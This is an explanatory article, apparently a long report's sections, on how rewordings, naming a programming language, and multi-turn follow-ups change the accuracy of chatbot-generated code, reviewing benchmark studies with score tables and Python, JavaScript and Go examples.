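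| Another tone, persona or output format | "You are a senior Python developer. This is urgent. Reply in JSON." | The code does, though its packaging changes. |

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a rewording as preserving the meaning if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes no information needed to find it. A rewording that only swaps in ordinary synonyms can fail this test. For the list [3, 1, 3, 2, 1], "get the unique items" could mean [3, 1, 2], with each item once, or [2], the only item that appears once.

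Adding a condition to a question can change which answers are correct. A requirement to keep the original order or use a particular programming language rules out answers that were correct before. A fact about the input can make a wrong answer correct. For example, Go's slices.Compact misses duplicates that aren't adjacent, but it removes all of them if the user adds that the slice is already sorted.

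When a user removes a detail, a chatbot that switches to a simpler method hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The case is borderline when the rest of the question still implies the missing detail. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) took a task that asked for a number to be inserted between all neighboring items of a list, and changed it to ask only for the number to be inserted into the list. The example below it still showed [1, 2, 3] becoming [1, 4, 2, 4, 3], so a careful reader could work out the rule.

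Adding urgency to a question shouldn't change the code in the answer. Adding "I'm a beginner" may reasonably change the explanation, and perhaps the choice of method. Adding "Reply with code only" leaves the chatbot little room to warn that the dictionary method works only for hashable items, so a grader who takes points off for the missing warning penalizes the chatbot for following the instruction.

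### Does a changed answer show that the system doesn't know?

Suppose a chatbot gives the dictionary method under one wording and the set method under another. It is tempting to argue as follows:

1. The two wordings ask the same thing.
2. A system that knows the answer gives it under both.
3. This system gives it under only one.

Therefore, the system doesn't know the answer. The logic is valid, but each premise can be false.

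Two wordings of a programming question may call for the same code but contain different information. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 95.7% of the short Python problems that Akli and colleagues gave it. It solved 96.3% when they paraphrased the descriptions but kept the functions' names, and 89.0% when they also made the names vaguer, for example by changing `intersperse` to `place_between`. To a programmer, "intersperse" means a specific operation, so the vaguer version arguably describes it less clearly.

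It is hard to show from one run of each wording that a chatbot gives the right answer under only one of them. If a chatbot is right in 90% of runs whatever the wording, a single run of each wording will produce one right and one wrong answer 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Search chatbots do vary between runs. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, put 200 questions that call for a list to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each from both Germany and the United States. Two answers to the same wording named a different first item 32% of the time. The researchers didn't grade the answers for correctness. Answers to objective questions varied less, so answers about code may also be more stable.

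The grading method can also create a difference in scores between wordings. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They concluded that much of the reported sensitivity to wording came from rigid scoring, which missed correct answers that were phrased in unexpected ways.

The premise that a system with the knowledge will always give the answer has two weaknesses. First, a search chatbot's knowledge includes the pages it finds, and a new wording can change those, so a wrong answer may come from the search rather than from what the model learned. Second, models sometimes fail at tasks they can do. In *From Failing to Passing*, Akli, Akli and colleagues (2026) rewrote programming tasks that models had failed, using rules that forbid new facts or hints. One rule turns "1 ≤ n ≤ 10⁵" into plain English with the same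 limits. The rules alone fixed up to 21.6% of the failures on one benchmark, while adding the failed test result to the original wording fixed at most 7.9%.

If a chatbot succeeds far more often under one of two equivalent wordings, over many runs and with the same grading, it can produce the answer but doesn't do so reliably. For a user who asks only once, that may be as bad as never being able to produce it.

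### Typos, synonyms and paraphrases

Early research, now mainly of historical interest, found that rewording had large effects. As Akli and colleagues recount, *ReCode* (2023) applied more than 30 meaning-preserving changes to short programming problems and found substantial drops in correctness. *NLPerturbator* then tested 18 kinds of variation based on how developers write, and reported a worst-case drop of 21.2%. In one of its examples, repeating the word "it" made a model called StarCoder write incorrect code.

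In *Code Roulette*, Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026) measured how much the code changes when the wording of a task changes, rather than whether the code works. They gave 62 tasks to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The tasks were 20 old and 20 new exercises from the practice website LeetCode, and 22 open-ended tasks of their own. They altered a growing share of each task with typos or synonyms, or paraphrased it more and more freely, and ran every version five times. They scored how similar the resulting programs were in structure, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical).

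Typos had the largest effect. Similarity fell to about 0.3 when 60% of the characters were wrong, though a person couldn't read such a question either. With synonyms and paraphrases, similarity dropped at the first small change and then declined slowly. The researchers' own tasks were the most sensitive, with similarity below 0.5 after changes to only 10% of the text. But repeated runs of the unaltered tasks had a similarity of only about 0.7, so much of the difference was not caused by wording.

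Correct programs can look very different, so low similarity scores don't show how often a chatbot's answers are wrong. Automatically replacing words with synonyms can also change the question. For example, a thesaurus might replace "string", which means text in programming, with "twine".

In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) look for the smallest rewording that changes what the generated code does. Their method generates many versions of a task and tries them in order of distance from the original until the model's code behaves differently. The average distance at which this happens measures how robust the model is. That distance was shorter for complex tasks and for advanced topics such as multi-threading, in which a program does several things at once. The four models tested, including Codex and Llama 2, are several generations old. The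 method also stops at the first difference, so one unlucky run can make a model look fragile.

Newer models are still affected. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) reports measurable drops for GPT-5, GPT-5-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 under most kinds of noise in short Python problems. Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly on subjects other than programming. The most harmful change to words or spacing, such as typos, lowered Claude's score by an average of 6.5 percentage points and GPT-5's by 9.3. The most harmful paraphrase lowered Claude's by 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its usual results may be better.

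These drops probably overstate the typical effect. Each is the worst result in a group of changes, and with only one run per version, the worst result is partly bad luck. Claude's low figure on paraphrased questions may understate the effect, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions clearer.

Rewording can also help. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on three versions of 38 application-building tasks, with three runs of each. The average score was 0.418 with the original wording, 0.497 with a clarified version and 0.492 with a paraphrase. The paper describes these differences as small. The paraphrase did about as well as the clarified version, so the improvement may have had little to do with clarity.

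### When vaguer questions produced better code

Akli and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, on two very different benchmarks. HumanEval has 164 Python problems with descriptions of about 231 characters each. The 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench come from programming contests and include a long description, limits on the input, examples and format rules. The researchers changed each description in three ways and ran each model once per version. The average change in the share of problems solved, in percentage points, was:

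| Change to the description | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer words and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Typos and formatting errors | −1.5 | −0.4 |

The top row isn't clear evidence of failure, because the tests still checked the requirement that the researchers had removed from the question. A model could answer the shorter question correctly and still fail the tests.

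Akli and colleagues attribute the contrast between the benchmarks to how often a problem repeats its requirements. A HumanEval problem may state a requirement only once, but a contest problem often also implies it in an example or a limit. This is plausible, and it suggests that users should include a sample input and output. Low scores also explain part of the contrast, since a model that solves only 7% of contest problems can't lose 12 points. They don't explain all of it, because Claude Sonnet 4 solved 51% of the contest problems and lost only 1.5 points when a requirement was missing.

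The average differences were small, but many individual results changed. When the wording was vaguer, Claude solved 52 contest problems it had failed before and failed 64 it had solved before.

To explain the improvements, the researchers compared the programs by hand. In one problem, a traveler has to visit every city on a network of roads. The correct formula subtracts the longest path from twice the total length of the roads. With the original wording, a model subtracted the longest single road and got 14 instead of 11. When the researchers deleted the upper limit on a road's length, the model used the correct formula. They think the limit had triggered a memorized shortcut. In another problem, changing "currency" to "resource" led a model to correctly work forward through a chain of exchanges rather than backward.

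Such explanations are easy to construct after the fact, and the overall counts give them little support. Vaguer wording fixed the code of at least two models on 69 contest problems. The ten models had 411 fixes in total, and if each model's fixes had fallen on problems at random, about 58 problems would have had at least two. The researchers take the shared fixes as a sign that the original wording was misleading. Removing requirements fixed the code of at least two models on 27 problems, compared with about 31 expected by chance. Some original wordings may well mislead models, but showing this would take repeated runs of both versions. Akli and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses rather than a test of them.

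Akli and colleagues also conclude that larger models are not consistently less sensitive, whereas Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, found that size reduced sensitivity across 50 open models. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, partly because Qin and colleagues measured changes in how parts of the prompt jointly affect a model's output score, not whether code passed tests. Also, in all three model families that Akli and colleagues tested at two sizes, vaguer words hurt the larger model less on HumanEval.

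### Persona, urgency and output format

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested prompts that combined several changes without altering the task. They used three output formats (free-form, JSON and XML), three personas (none, a developer, and a senior developer with 15 years of experience) and three levels of urgency. The most urgent version described a system outage and threatened the loss of a job. Five OpenAI models answered 164 Python problems once under each of the 27 combinations, producing 22,140 answers.

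The "gap" in this table is explained below it:

| Model | Plain prompt | Lowest of 27 | Highest of 27 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 73.8% | 70.1% | 84.8% | −7.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 75.0% | 87.8% | −4.2 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 87.2% | 83.5% | 90.2% | +1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 84.8% | 90.9% | +1.3 points |
| o3-mini | 59.8% | 59.8% | 91.5% | not calculated |

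The gap is the difference between the actual score and a prediction for prompts that change all three things at once:

gap = actual − (plain + Δformat + Δpersona + Δurgency)

Each Δ is the change in score when the prompt has only that one feature. The largest gap between the score predicted from these separate effects and the actual score was for GPT-4o mini with JSON, the senior persona and moderate urgency. The predicted score was 85.4%, but the model scored 73.2%, which is 12.2 points lower.

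Jadhav and colleagues call this "degradation", which is misleading. The same model scored 73.8% with the plain prompt, so it solved one fewer problem out of 164 with the full combination. The improvement that each feature had brought on its own disappeared. Six of the eight triple combinations scored higher than the plain prompt for GPT-4o mini, and none scored below it for GPT-4o.

The prediction is also sensitive to errors in the plain score. Each Δ is measured from the plain score, so the prediction equals the sum of the three single-feature scores minus twice the plain score. If the plain score were 3 points too low by chance, all eight predictions would be 6 points too high. With only one run per problem, such an error could account for much of the pattern.

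The GPT-4.1 models' resistance doesn't depend on that formula. Their scores varied by 6 to 7 points across all 27 prompts, compared with 13 to 15 for the GPT-4o models. Jadhav and colleagues attribute the smaller range to OpenAI's work on making GPT-4.1 follow instructions better. GPT-4.1 also started closer to 100%, which left less room for gains. Personas changed the average by less than 1.7 points for all four models.

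The strangest result came from o3-mini, which solved 59.8% of the problems with the plain prompt but about 88% when asked for JSON or XML, and at least 77% with any added feature. The researchers suggest that a fixed format complements the model's hidden reasoning, but that wouldn't explain why a persona or an urgent tone alone also helped so much. Their software may instead have failed to extract the code from some replies to the plain prompt, which would make the 59.8% a measurement error. The same software had to correct for line breaks in JSON, which otherwise reduced scores to almost zero.

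### Which sites a chatbot cites

None of these experiments on code used a search chatbot, and the available evidence on search chatbots is about citations. In *Generative Engine Optimization*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's ordinary web search 100 questions about consumer products, then repeated each question using seven templates. Five templates added a request for a short justification, sources, direct quotes, confidence scores or a ranking. The other two turned the question into a command or a string of keywords.

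To compare the sites cited for the original and reworded questions, the researchers divided the number of shared sites by the number of distinct sites across both lists. Two lists of six sites each, with three in common, would score 3/9, or 0.33. Many of the chatbots' scores were between 0.3 and 0.7. Google's were often near 0.1 for templates that added a request, but mostly 0.5 to 0.7 for commands and keywords. Ordinary search may have treated words such as "quotes" as part of the topic.

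The study doesn't compare these scores with repeated runs of the original wording. In Sielinski's experiment, which repeated the same queries, the overlap was about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity. The questions and product versions differed between the studies, but much of the change that Chen, Wang and colleagues found could have occurred without any rewording. They also didn't check whether the answers were right.

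Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, provide a better comparison. In 200 searches, they changed "what is" to "what's", abbreviated a name such as "United States", added a question mark, or did the reverse. They compared the cited pages with a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top of the list:

| System | Same query twice | After a cosmetic edit |
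|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Overviews | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Google's ordinary results | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 0.52 | 0.50 |

A change as small as an apostrophe seems to affect which pages AI Overviews finds. Gemini varied almost as much when a query was repeated unchanged as when it was edited. The repeated searches came from a separate sample of 100 queries, so part of each difference may come from the samples containing different queries.

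When the edited search led to different pages, the text of the AI Overview tended to differ more (correlation 0.62), but different text can contain the same answer. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that identical queries often retrieved substantially different sources while the answers used similar language. For a common programming task, hundreds of pages may recommend the same code, so it hardly matters which one the chatbot finds. A change in sources is riskier when only a few pages explain the right function or option, as may be the case for `bw_adjust`.

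## Why naming a programming language changes the answer

Adding a language constraint such as "in Go" to a question changes the task as well as the wording. It rules out code in every other language, and it can make a different method the right one. The studies in this section tested coding agents and chat models without search, not search-engine chatbots.

### The duplicates question in three languages

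Suppose three people ask how to remove duplicates from a list and keep the order, one in JavaScript, one in Python and one in Go. Each language has a short piece of code that looks like the answer:

| Language | Code | Result for "b", "a", "b" |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | `[...new Set(xs)]` | "b", "a" |
| Python | `list(set(xs))` | "b", "a" or "a", "b" |
| Go | `slices.Compact(xs)` | "b", "a", "b" |

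Only the JavaScript code is correct, because a JavaScript set, unlike a Python one, keeps its items in the order in which the program added them. Python needs the dictionary method, and Go, where the two copies of "b" aren't adjacent, needs a loop:

```go
seen := make(map[string]bool)
var out []string
for _, s := range xs {
    if !seen[s] {
        seen[s] = true
        out = append(out, s)
    }
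}
```

When a chatbot carries an answer over from one language to another, it can state an error with confidence. "Turn the list into a set, which keeps items in the order they were added" is correct for JavaScript, but Python sets don't preserve that order. "Store the items as keys, then read the keys back in order" works with a Python dictionary, but the closest equivalent in Go, a map, returns its keys in no fixed order. Someone who knows the language where the advice works may not notice the error.

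The language also affects whether the user notices a mistake. If the items are lists, Python's dictionary method stops with an error, and a Go map with slices as keys won't compile. The JavaScript code runs without an error but leaves the duplicates in, because a set treats two separate arrays as different items even if their contents match.

Naming a language could change how often a chatbot is right in at least four ways:

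- If the question names no language, the system has to choose one, and it often chooses Python. Researchers have measured this.
- Models have learned from less text in rarer languages. Researchers have measured lower scores in some of them, but how much of the difference comes from the amount of text is partly conjecture.
- A model may confuse languages with similar syntax or libraries, as in the set example. This is mostly conjecture, although researchers have counted errors that could arise in this way.
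- A search that includes the name of a language may find different pages. This is likely, but its effect on correctness is conjecture.

### Python as the default

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, tested which programming languages LLMs write in when the prompt doesn't name one. They tested eight models released between 2022 and 2024, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the small Llama 3.2 3B. They took tasks from six benchmarks, removed every task that mentioned a language, and used at most 200 from each benchmark. They asked each model for a solution and an explanation three times per task, each time in a new session.

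Python appeared in the answers to 90% to 97% of the tasks, depending on the model. These figures slightly overstate how often the models default to Python, because a task counts even if only one of its three answers used it.

The results were quite different for AixBench, which takes its task descriptions from comments in Java projects. Although the remaining descriptions didn't name Java, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used Java for 53.5% of them and Python for 38.8%. The wording presumably contained clues, such as terms that Java programmers use. All the other models except Claude 3.5 Haiku still used Python more often than Java.

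Twist and colleagues then chose five projects for which they considered Python a poor choice, mainly because it is slow or handles parallel work badly:

- a web server for many simultaneous requests
- an application with a graphical interface for several operating systems
- a trading platform that has to react very quickly
- a library for running tasks in parallel
- a command-line program that works closely with the operating system

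The researchers asked each of eight models 100 times to "write the initial code" for each of five projects, which gave 40 combinations of model and project. Python was the most used language in 23 of them and JavaScript in 8. The study's figure of 58% for Python is the share of combinations in which it was the most used language, not the share of programs written in it. No model used Rust, a fast language that the researchers considered suitable for several of the projects.

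It is debatable whether Python was a poor choice, since a programmer might prototype a trading platform in Python and rewrite the slow parts later. But the models themselves tended to recommend other languages. When the researchers asked for a ranked list of languages for the trading platform, seven of the eight models put C++ first, yet seven of the eight used Python most often when they wrote the code. Across all 40 combinations, the top recommendation matched the most used language only 7 times.

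A short instruction largely closed this gap. The researchers told two of the models to think about the language, double-check their choice or list the best languages before writing any code. The top recommendation was then the most used language in 23 of 30 cases. For the trading platform, GPT-4o-mini went from using Python in every answer to using C++ in every answer when told to list the best languages first. So a user who doesn't know which language to name can ask for a comparison before asking for code.

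Real questions seem to produce a weaker default to Python than benchmark tasks do. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examined ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. When the user's first message named no language, Python made up more than a third of the generated code, followed by Bash, C++, HTML and JavaScript. One likely reason is that many real requests imply a language without naming it. For example, a web page needs HTML, and a terminal command probably needs Bash.

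Newer models still use Python often, even when they have reason to choose another language. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, 200 working programs with their documentation but not their source code. The models, running as coding agents without internet access, had to rebuild each program in any language they liked. None of the originals was in Python, and most were in Rust, Go, C or C++. The agents used Python in 36% of the 1,800 runs and the original's language in half. Rebuilding a program is too different from answering a question for these results to show whether the default to Python has weakened since 2024.

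### The same problems in different languages

To compare how well a model handles different languages, researchers need to give it the same problems in each one. MultiPL-E (2023), an early benchmark of this kind, translated two sets of short Python problems and their tests into 19 languages. According to *Multi-Agent Strategies for Bridging Programming Language Gaps in Code Generation* (2025), models consistently did much better on such benchmarks in Python, Java and JavaScript than in Rust, Julia, Haskell and Perl.

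The gaps in accuracy between popular languages can now be small. Zhang and Kothari (2025), in *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation*, gave six models 944 LeetCode problems in Python, C++, Java, JavaScript and Go, with one attempt per language. All six did best in Python. GPT-4.1 solved 86.6% of the problems in Python and 83.3% in JavaScript, its weakest language. For the other models, the gap between Python and the weakest language was 2.3 to 5.4 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more. In Python, DeepSeek-R1 solved 89.3% of the problems and Llama 3.3 solved 54.8%.

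Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LCB*, found much larger gaps for some models. They took programming-contest problems published between February and May 2025 and ran 24 models ten times on each problem in 12 languages. These are the average shares of problems solved by three of the strongest models and one unusual one:

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go | Rust | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
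| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1% | 70.5% | 69.9% | 70.5% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 74.0% | 67.0% | 56.7% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 66.3% | 64.6% | 55.0% | 63.1% | 62.3% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4% | 10.8% | 11.5% | 2.8% | 6.0% |

A model's Python score can thus be a poor guide to its performance in another language. Qwen3 beat GPT-OSS by about 3 points in Python but trailed it by about 23 in Rust. OpenReasoning-Nemotron nearly matched DeepSeek-R1 in Python and almost completely failed in Rust. Ivanova and colleagues link this to a lack of explicit training in several languages.

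The size of the gap also depends on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.6 points lower in Go than in Python on Zhang and Kothari's problems, but a later version scored 11.3 points lower on Multi-LCB, the test by Ivanova and colleagues. Zhang and Kothari supplied the outline of a function for the model to complete, whereas Multi-LCB required a whole program that read its input as text and printed the result in an exact format. A program could use the right method and still fail because it read the input incorrectly. Some of the LeetCode problems may also have been in the models' training data.

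In Multi-LCB, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 28.8% of the problems in TypeScript but only 6.3% in JavaScript. TypeScript is essentially JavaScript with types added, so a model that can solve a problem in TypeScript should usually be able to solve it in JavaScript too. The gap therefore looks more like a formatting problem than a lack of knowledge.

For someone who asks a chatbot for a single function, Zhang and Kothari's gaps of a few points are probably the better guide, at least among popular languages. Neither study included the leading models of late 2026, and Multi-LCB left out all proprietary models. On easier problems, the gap between Python and JavaScript has disappeared for the best models. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80 short problems, and the top models solved all of them in both languages. There might still be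 a gap on harder problems.

These comparisons also leave out questions like the one about duplicates. Contest organizers design problems to work in many languages and avoid features specific to any one. That makes the comparison fair, but we learn little from it about whether a model will correctly answer that `slices.Compact` removes only adjacent duplicates. The gaps could be larger for questions about a language's own functions.

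### Comparisons that use different questions

Many benchmarks score each language on a different set of questions. In *SWE-Nexus* (2026), coding agents completed an average of 12.7% of the JavaScript tasks and 37.1% of the Java tasks. The tasks come from existing software projects, so the JavaScript ones may have been harder. RubberDuckBench's low Python score could also reflect harder questions.

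Suppose a chatbot solves 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones in both Python and Java. If 80% of the Python questions are hard and 80% of the Java questions are easy, it will score 42% in Python and 78% in Java, a 36-point gap that comes entirely from the choice of questions.

The same caution applies to *PolyCodeEval* (2026), which draws its tasks from 58 software projects in five languages and reports that performance varies widely between languages. In *IndustryCode* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved more than 60% of the smaller problems in Python and C++, while most models scored close to zero in Stata, a language for statistics. A gap that large probably reflects some weakness in Stata, but it can't show how much worse a model would do on the same problem in Stata than in Python or C++. These scores are still useful for comparing models within one language.

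### What might cause the gaps

The usual explanation, the amount of training text, can't account for all the differences. Sharma and Chopra counted public projects on GitHub labeled with each language and found 684,596 for Python and 648,084 for JavaScript. Yet five of Zhang and Kothari's six models did worst on JavaScript. Project counts are only a rough measure of training text, but a shortage of JavaScript is not a plausible cause.

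Scarcity is a more plausible cause in very rare languages. Sharma and Chopra also tested their 80 problems in five languages invented largely as jokes or puzzles, including Brainfuck and Shakespeare. GitHub had 2,028 projects for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare. The models received each language's documentation with the question. With a single attempt and no examples, none solved more than 6.2% of the problems in any of the five languages. Even with error messages and up to five attempts, the best result was 11.2%.

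These languages are both rare and hard to write, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. A follow-up suggests the low scores also depended on how the models had to work. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let coding agents run and correct their code in four of the languages. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, but Kimi K2.5 solved only 11.3%.

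The two strongest agents often wrote a Python program that produced the Brainfuck code for them. When the researchers banned this, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27, down from 64. A search-engine chatbot that can't run code is closer to the first experiment than to the second. Finding the manual for a rare language may not be enough for such a chatbot to answer correctly.

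Confusion between languages is harder to demonstrate. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) describes C++ code in which GPT-4.1-mini used the number type `uint32_t` without including the file that defines it. The study also has a category for code that breaks Rust's ownership rules, which determine which part of a program is responsible for a piece of data. Such mistakes show that a model broke a rule of the language it was using, but not that it was following another language's rules. Researchers could test for confusion by checking whether the faulty code or explanation would be correct in a similar language, as the claim about sets would be.

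Zhang and Kothari's results show why the type of error matters. DeepSeek-R1's Go programs gave wrong output slightly less often than its Python programs (7.5% compared with 8.2%). Go's overall score was lower mainly because 3.0% of the programs didn't compile. Across the six models, this share ranged from 2.0% to 7.1%. Go rejects a program that contains an unused variable or import, whereas Python will run it. A compile error takes the user time to fix, but the user can't miss it, so Go's lower score partly reflects earlier detection of mistakes.

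### When naming a language should help

Naming the language should help most when the person needs code in a particular language and the question doesn't otherwise reveal which. Suppose a chatbot uses Python unless told otherwise, and its code is right 95% of the time in Python and 90% in Go. For a programmer who needs Go, adding "in Go" to the question raises the share of usable answers from zero to 90%. For someone who would accept any language, it lowers that share from 95% to 90%. A study could therefore find that naming Go helps or hurts, depending on whether its graders accept Python when the question names no language.

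Naming the language can also settle what a word means. In Go, a map stores values under keys, but in Python, `map` is a function that applies another function to each item in a list. The question "How do I filter a map?" therefore means something different in each language. If the user has already pasted Go code or mentioned a library such as pandas, the language is clear, and naming it should make little difference.

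Naming a language is more likely to make the answer worse when the model performs poorly in that language or when another language suits the task better. Users may have to use the language anyway because the rest of their project is written in it. They then have more reason to test the code carefully, especially since models' stated confidence falls too little in languages they handle badly.

Restricting the language can also improve results by moving a model away from a bad choice. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues required the agents to use a different language from the original program's. Scores rose by 4.2% for all three GPT models, fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and hardly changed for the other four models. The share of runs in Python rose from 36% to 51%. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may not know which language suits a task and their own abilities. The Opus models'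 scores may have fallen because they had been relying partly on memory of the original code, which is harder to reuse in another language.

Naming a language also affects which pages a search-engine chatbot retrieves. "In Go" could lead the system to Go's documentation and away from Python tutorials, which should reduce carried-over errors. But if the system omits the language when it rewrites the query, or treats "go" as an ordinary verb, the model may receive pages about the wrong language. A cosmetic edit changed many of the pages behind Google's AI Overviews, so adding a language's name probably changes them too. We can't tell from these experiments whether the new pages make the code more accurate. Copilot would be a convenient system to test first, because it shows the exact query it sent to Bing.

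## How follow-ups in the same conversation change the answer

A follow-up differs from a rewording in a fresh session because the chatbot also reads the earlier conversation, including its own answer. This helps when the answer was nearly right and the user wants one line changed, but it can do harm when the answer was wrong and the chatbot builds on it. The evidence comes from chat models without search and from agents that could search or run code, not from search-engine chatbots.

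### Four kinds of follow-up

Suppose a user asks how to remove duplicates from a Python list and keep the order, and the chatbot suggests `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))`. The user's second message might do one of four things:

| Kind | Example | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Add a condition | "The items are dictionaries." | Find a method that works for dictionaries and still keeps the order |
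| Change a condition | "Sort the result instead." | Drop the old requirement about order |
| Report an error | "It stops with: unhashable type: 'dict'." | Work out the cause and fix it |
| Doubt the answer | "Are you sure?" | Check the answer, and change it only if it is wrong |

One message can combine several of these. Suppose the user writes that the items are dictionaries and that the code raises an error. Python can't use one dictionary as a key in another, so the first method can't work. A loop can, though it is slow for long lists:

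```python
out = []
for d in xs:
    if d not in out:
        out.append(d)
```

The chatbot might instead suggest `[dict(t) for t in {tuple(d.items()) for d in xs}]`. This usually removes the error and the duplicates, but it loses the order of the items because it passes them through a set. The user mentioned the order only in the first message, and someone watching for the error to disappear may not notice that the order has changed. A search-engine chatbot could also run a new search for "python remove duplicate dictionaries", which doesn't mention order.

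### When the details arrive one at a time

The user could have put all this in one question. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference it makes to spread a question over several messages. They took complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into "shards", short messages that together contain the same information. One original question is how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first shard contains only the question of how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight. Later shards give the rate, the target and the melting.

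A language model played the user. It revealed at most one shard per message, choosing which to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. Whenever the tested model offered a full answer, software scored it. The conversation ended when an answer was correct or the shards ran out, so the tested model could make several attempts.

In one control, the model received the original instruction in a single message. In the other, it received all the shards at once as a bulleted list. If a model did well with the list but badly in the conversation, splitting the instruction could not have lost essential information.

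The researchers ran 15 models on 600 instructions for six kinds of task, ten times in each setting. On average, scores were 39% lower in conversation than with the original instruction, but only about 5% lower with the list. The code tasks, which asked for a Python function, gave these success rates:

| Model | Original instruction | All shards in one message | Shards over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
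| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4% | 95.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 82.9% | 61.3% |
| o3 | 86.4% | 87.2% | 53.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0% | 76.2% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 52.7% | 51.6% |
| Average of all 15 models | 72.1% | 65.6% | 50.6% |

For code, then, almost a third of the average drop had already appeared with the list, so that part came from the rewording rather than the conversation. For Llama 3.3 70B, nearly all of the drop came from the rewording.

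Laban and colleagues identify several likely causes. Models often wrote a full solution before they had the details, and filled the gaps with assumptions. They then relied too heavily on these early attempts, patching them into longer answers. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between.

Few people reveal a question in such small pieces. But when the researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight shards, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less reliable with only two. The two models did about as well as with the whole text in a translation task, where each message added sentences they could translate separately. The risk seems greatest when a late detail changes the whole solution, as "the items are dictionaries" does.

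### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average can mean that a model has lost the ability to solve some tasks, or that it solves them only some of the time. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues scored each of the ten runs of a task from 0 to 100 and calculated:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

They then averaged each measure over all the tasks. Their own example has ten tasks with ten runs each:

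| Results | Average score | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine tasks solved in every run, one never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Six tasks solved in every run, four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Nine tasks solved in six or seven runs each, one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |

The real results looked more like the bottom row than the middle one. When models received the task through a conversation instead of the original instruction, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. In conversation, a model's good and bad runs of the same task differed by about 50 points.

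These measures are coarse for code that either passes or fails. A task solved in two of ten runs and a task solved in eight both get an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. The average score distinguishes them.

Making the models less random didn't make them reliable in conversation. At the lowest randomness setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 with the original instruction but stayed around 30 in conversation. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

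### Newer models

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested more recent models on conversations in which the user adds details, changes them or switches to a related task. Every conversation ends with the request from the original benchmark, so the original tests still apply. These are the results for GPT-5.5, with each kind of change occurring twice:

| Conversation | School mathematics | Database queries | Search agent | Coding agent |
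|---|---|---|---|---|
| One complete message | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Details added | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Details changed | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Task switched | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All three | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Adding details lowered GPT-5.5's scores in mathematics and database queries far less than conversation lowered those of the earlier models, though the experiments differ. Switching tasks did more harm than adding details. The coding test had only 50 tasks, so the fall from 86% to 80% means three fewer tasks solved. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by one task.

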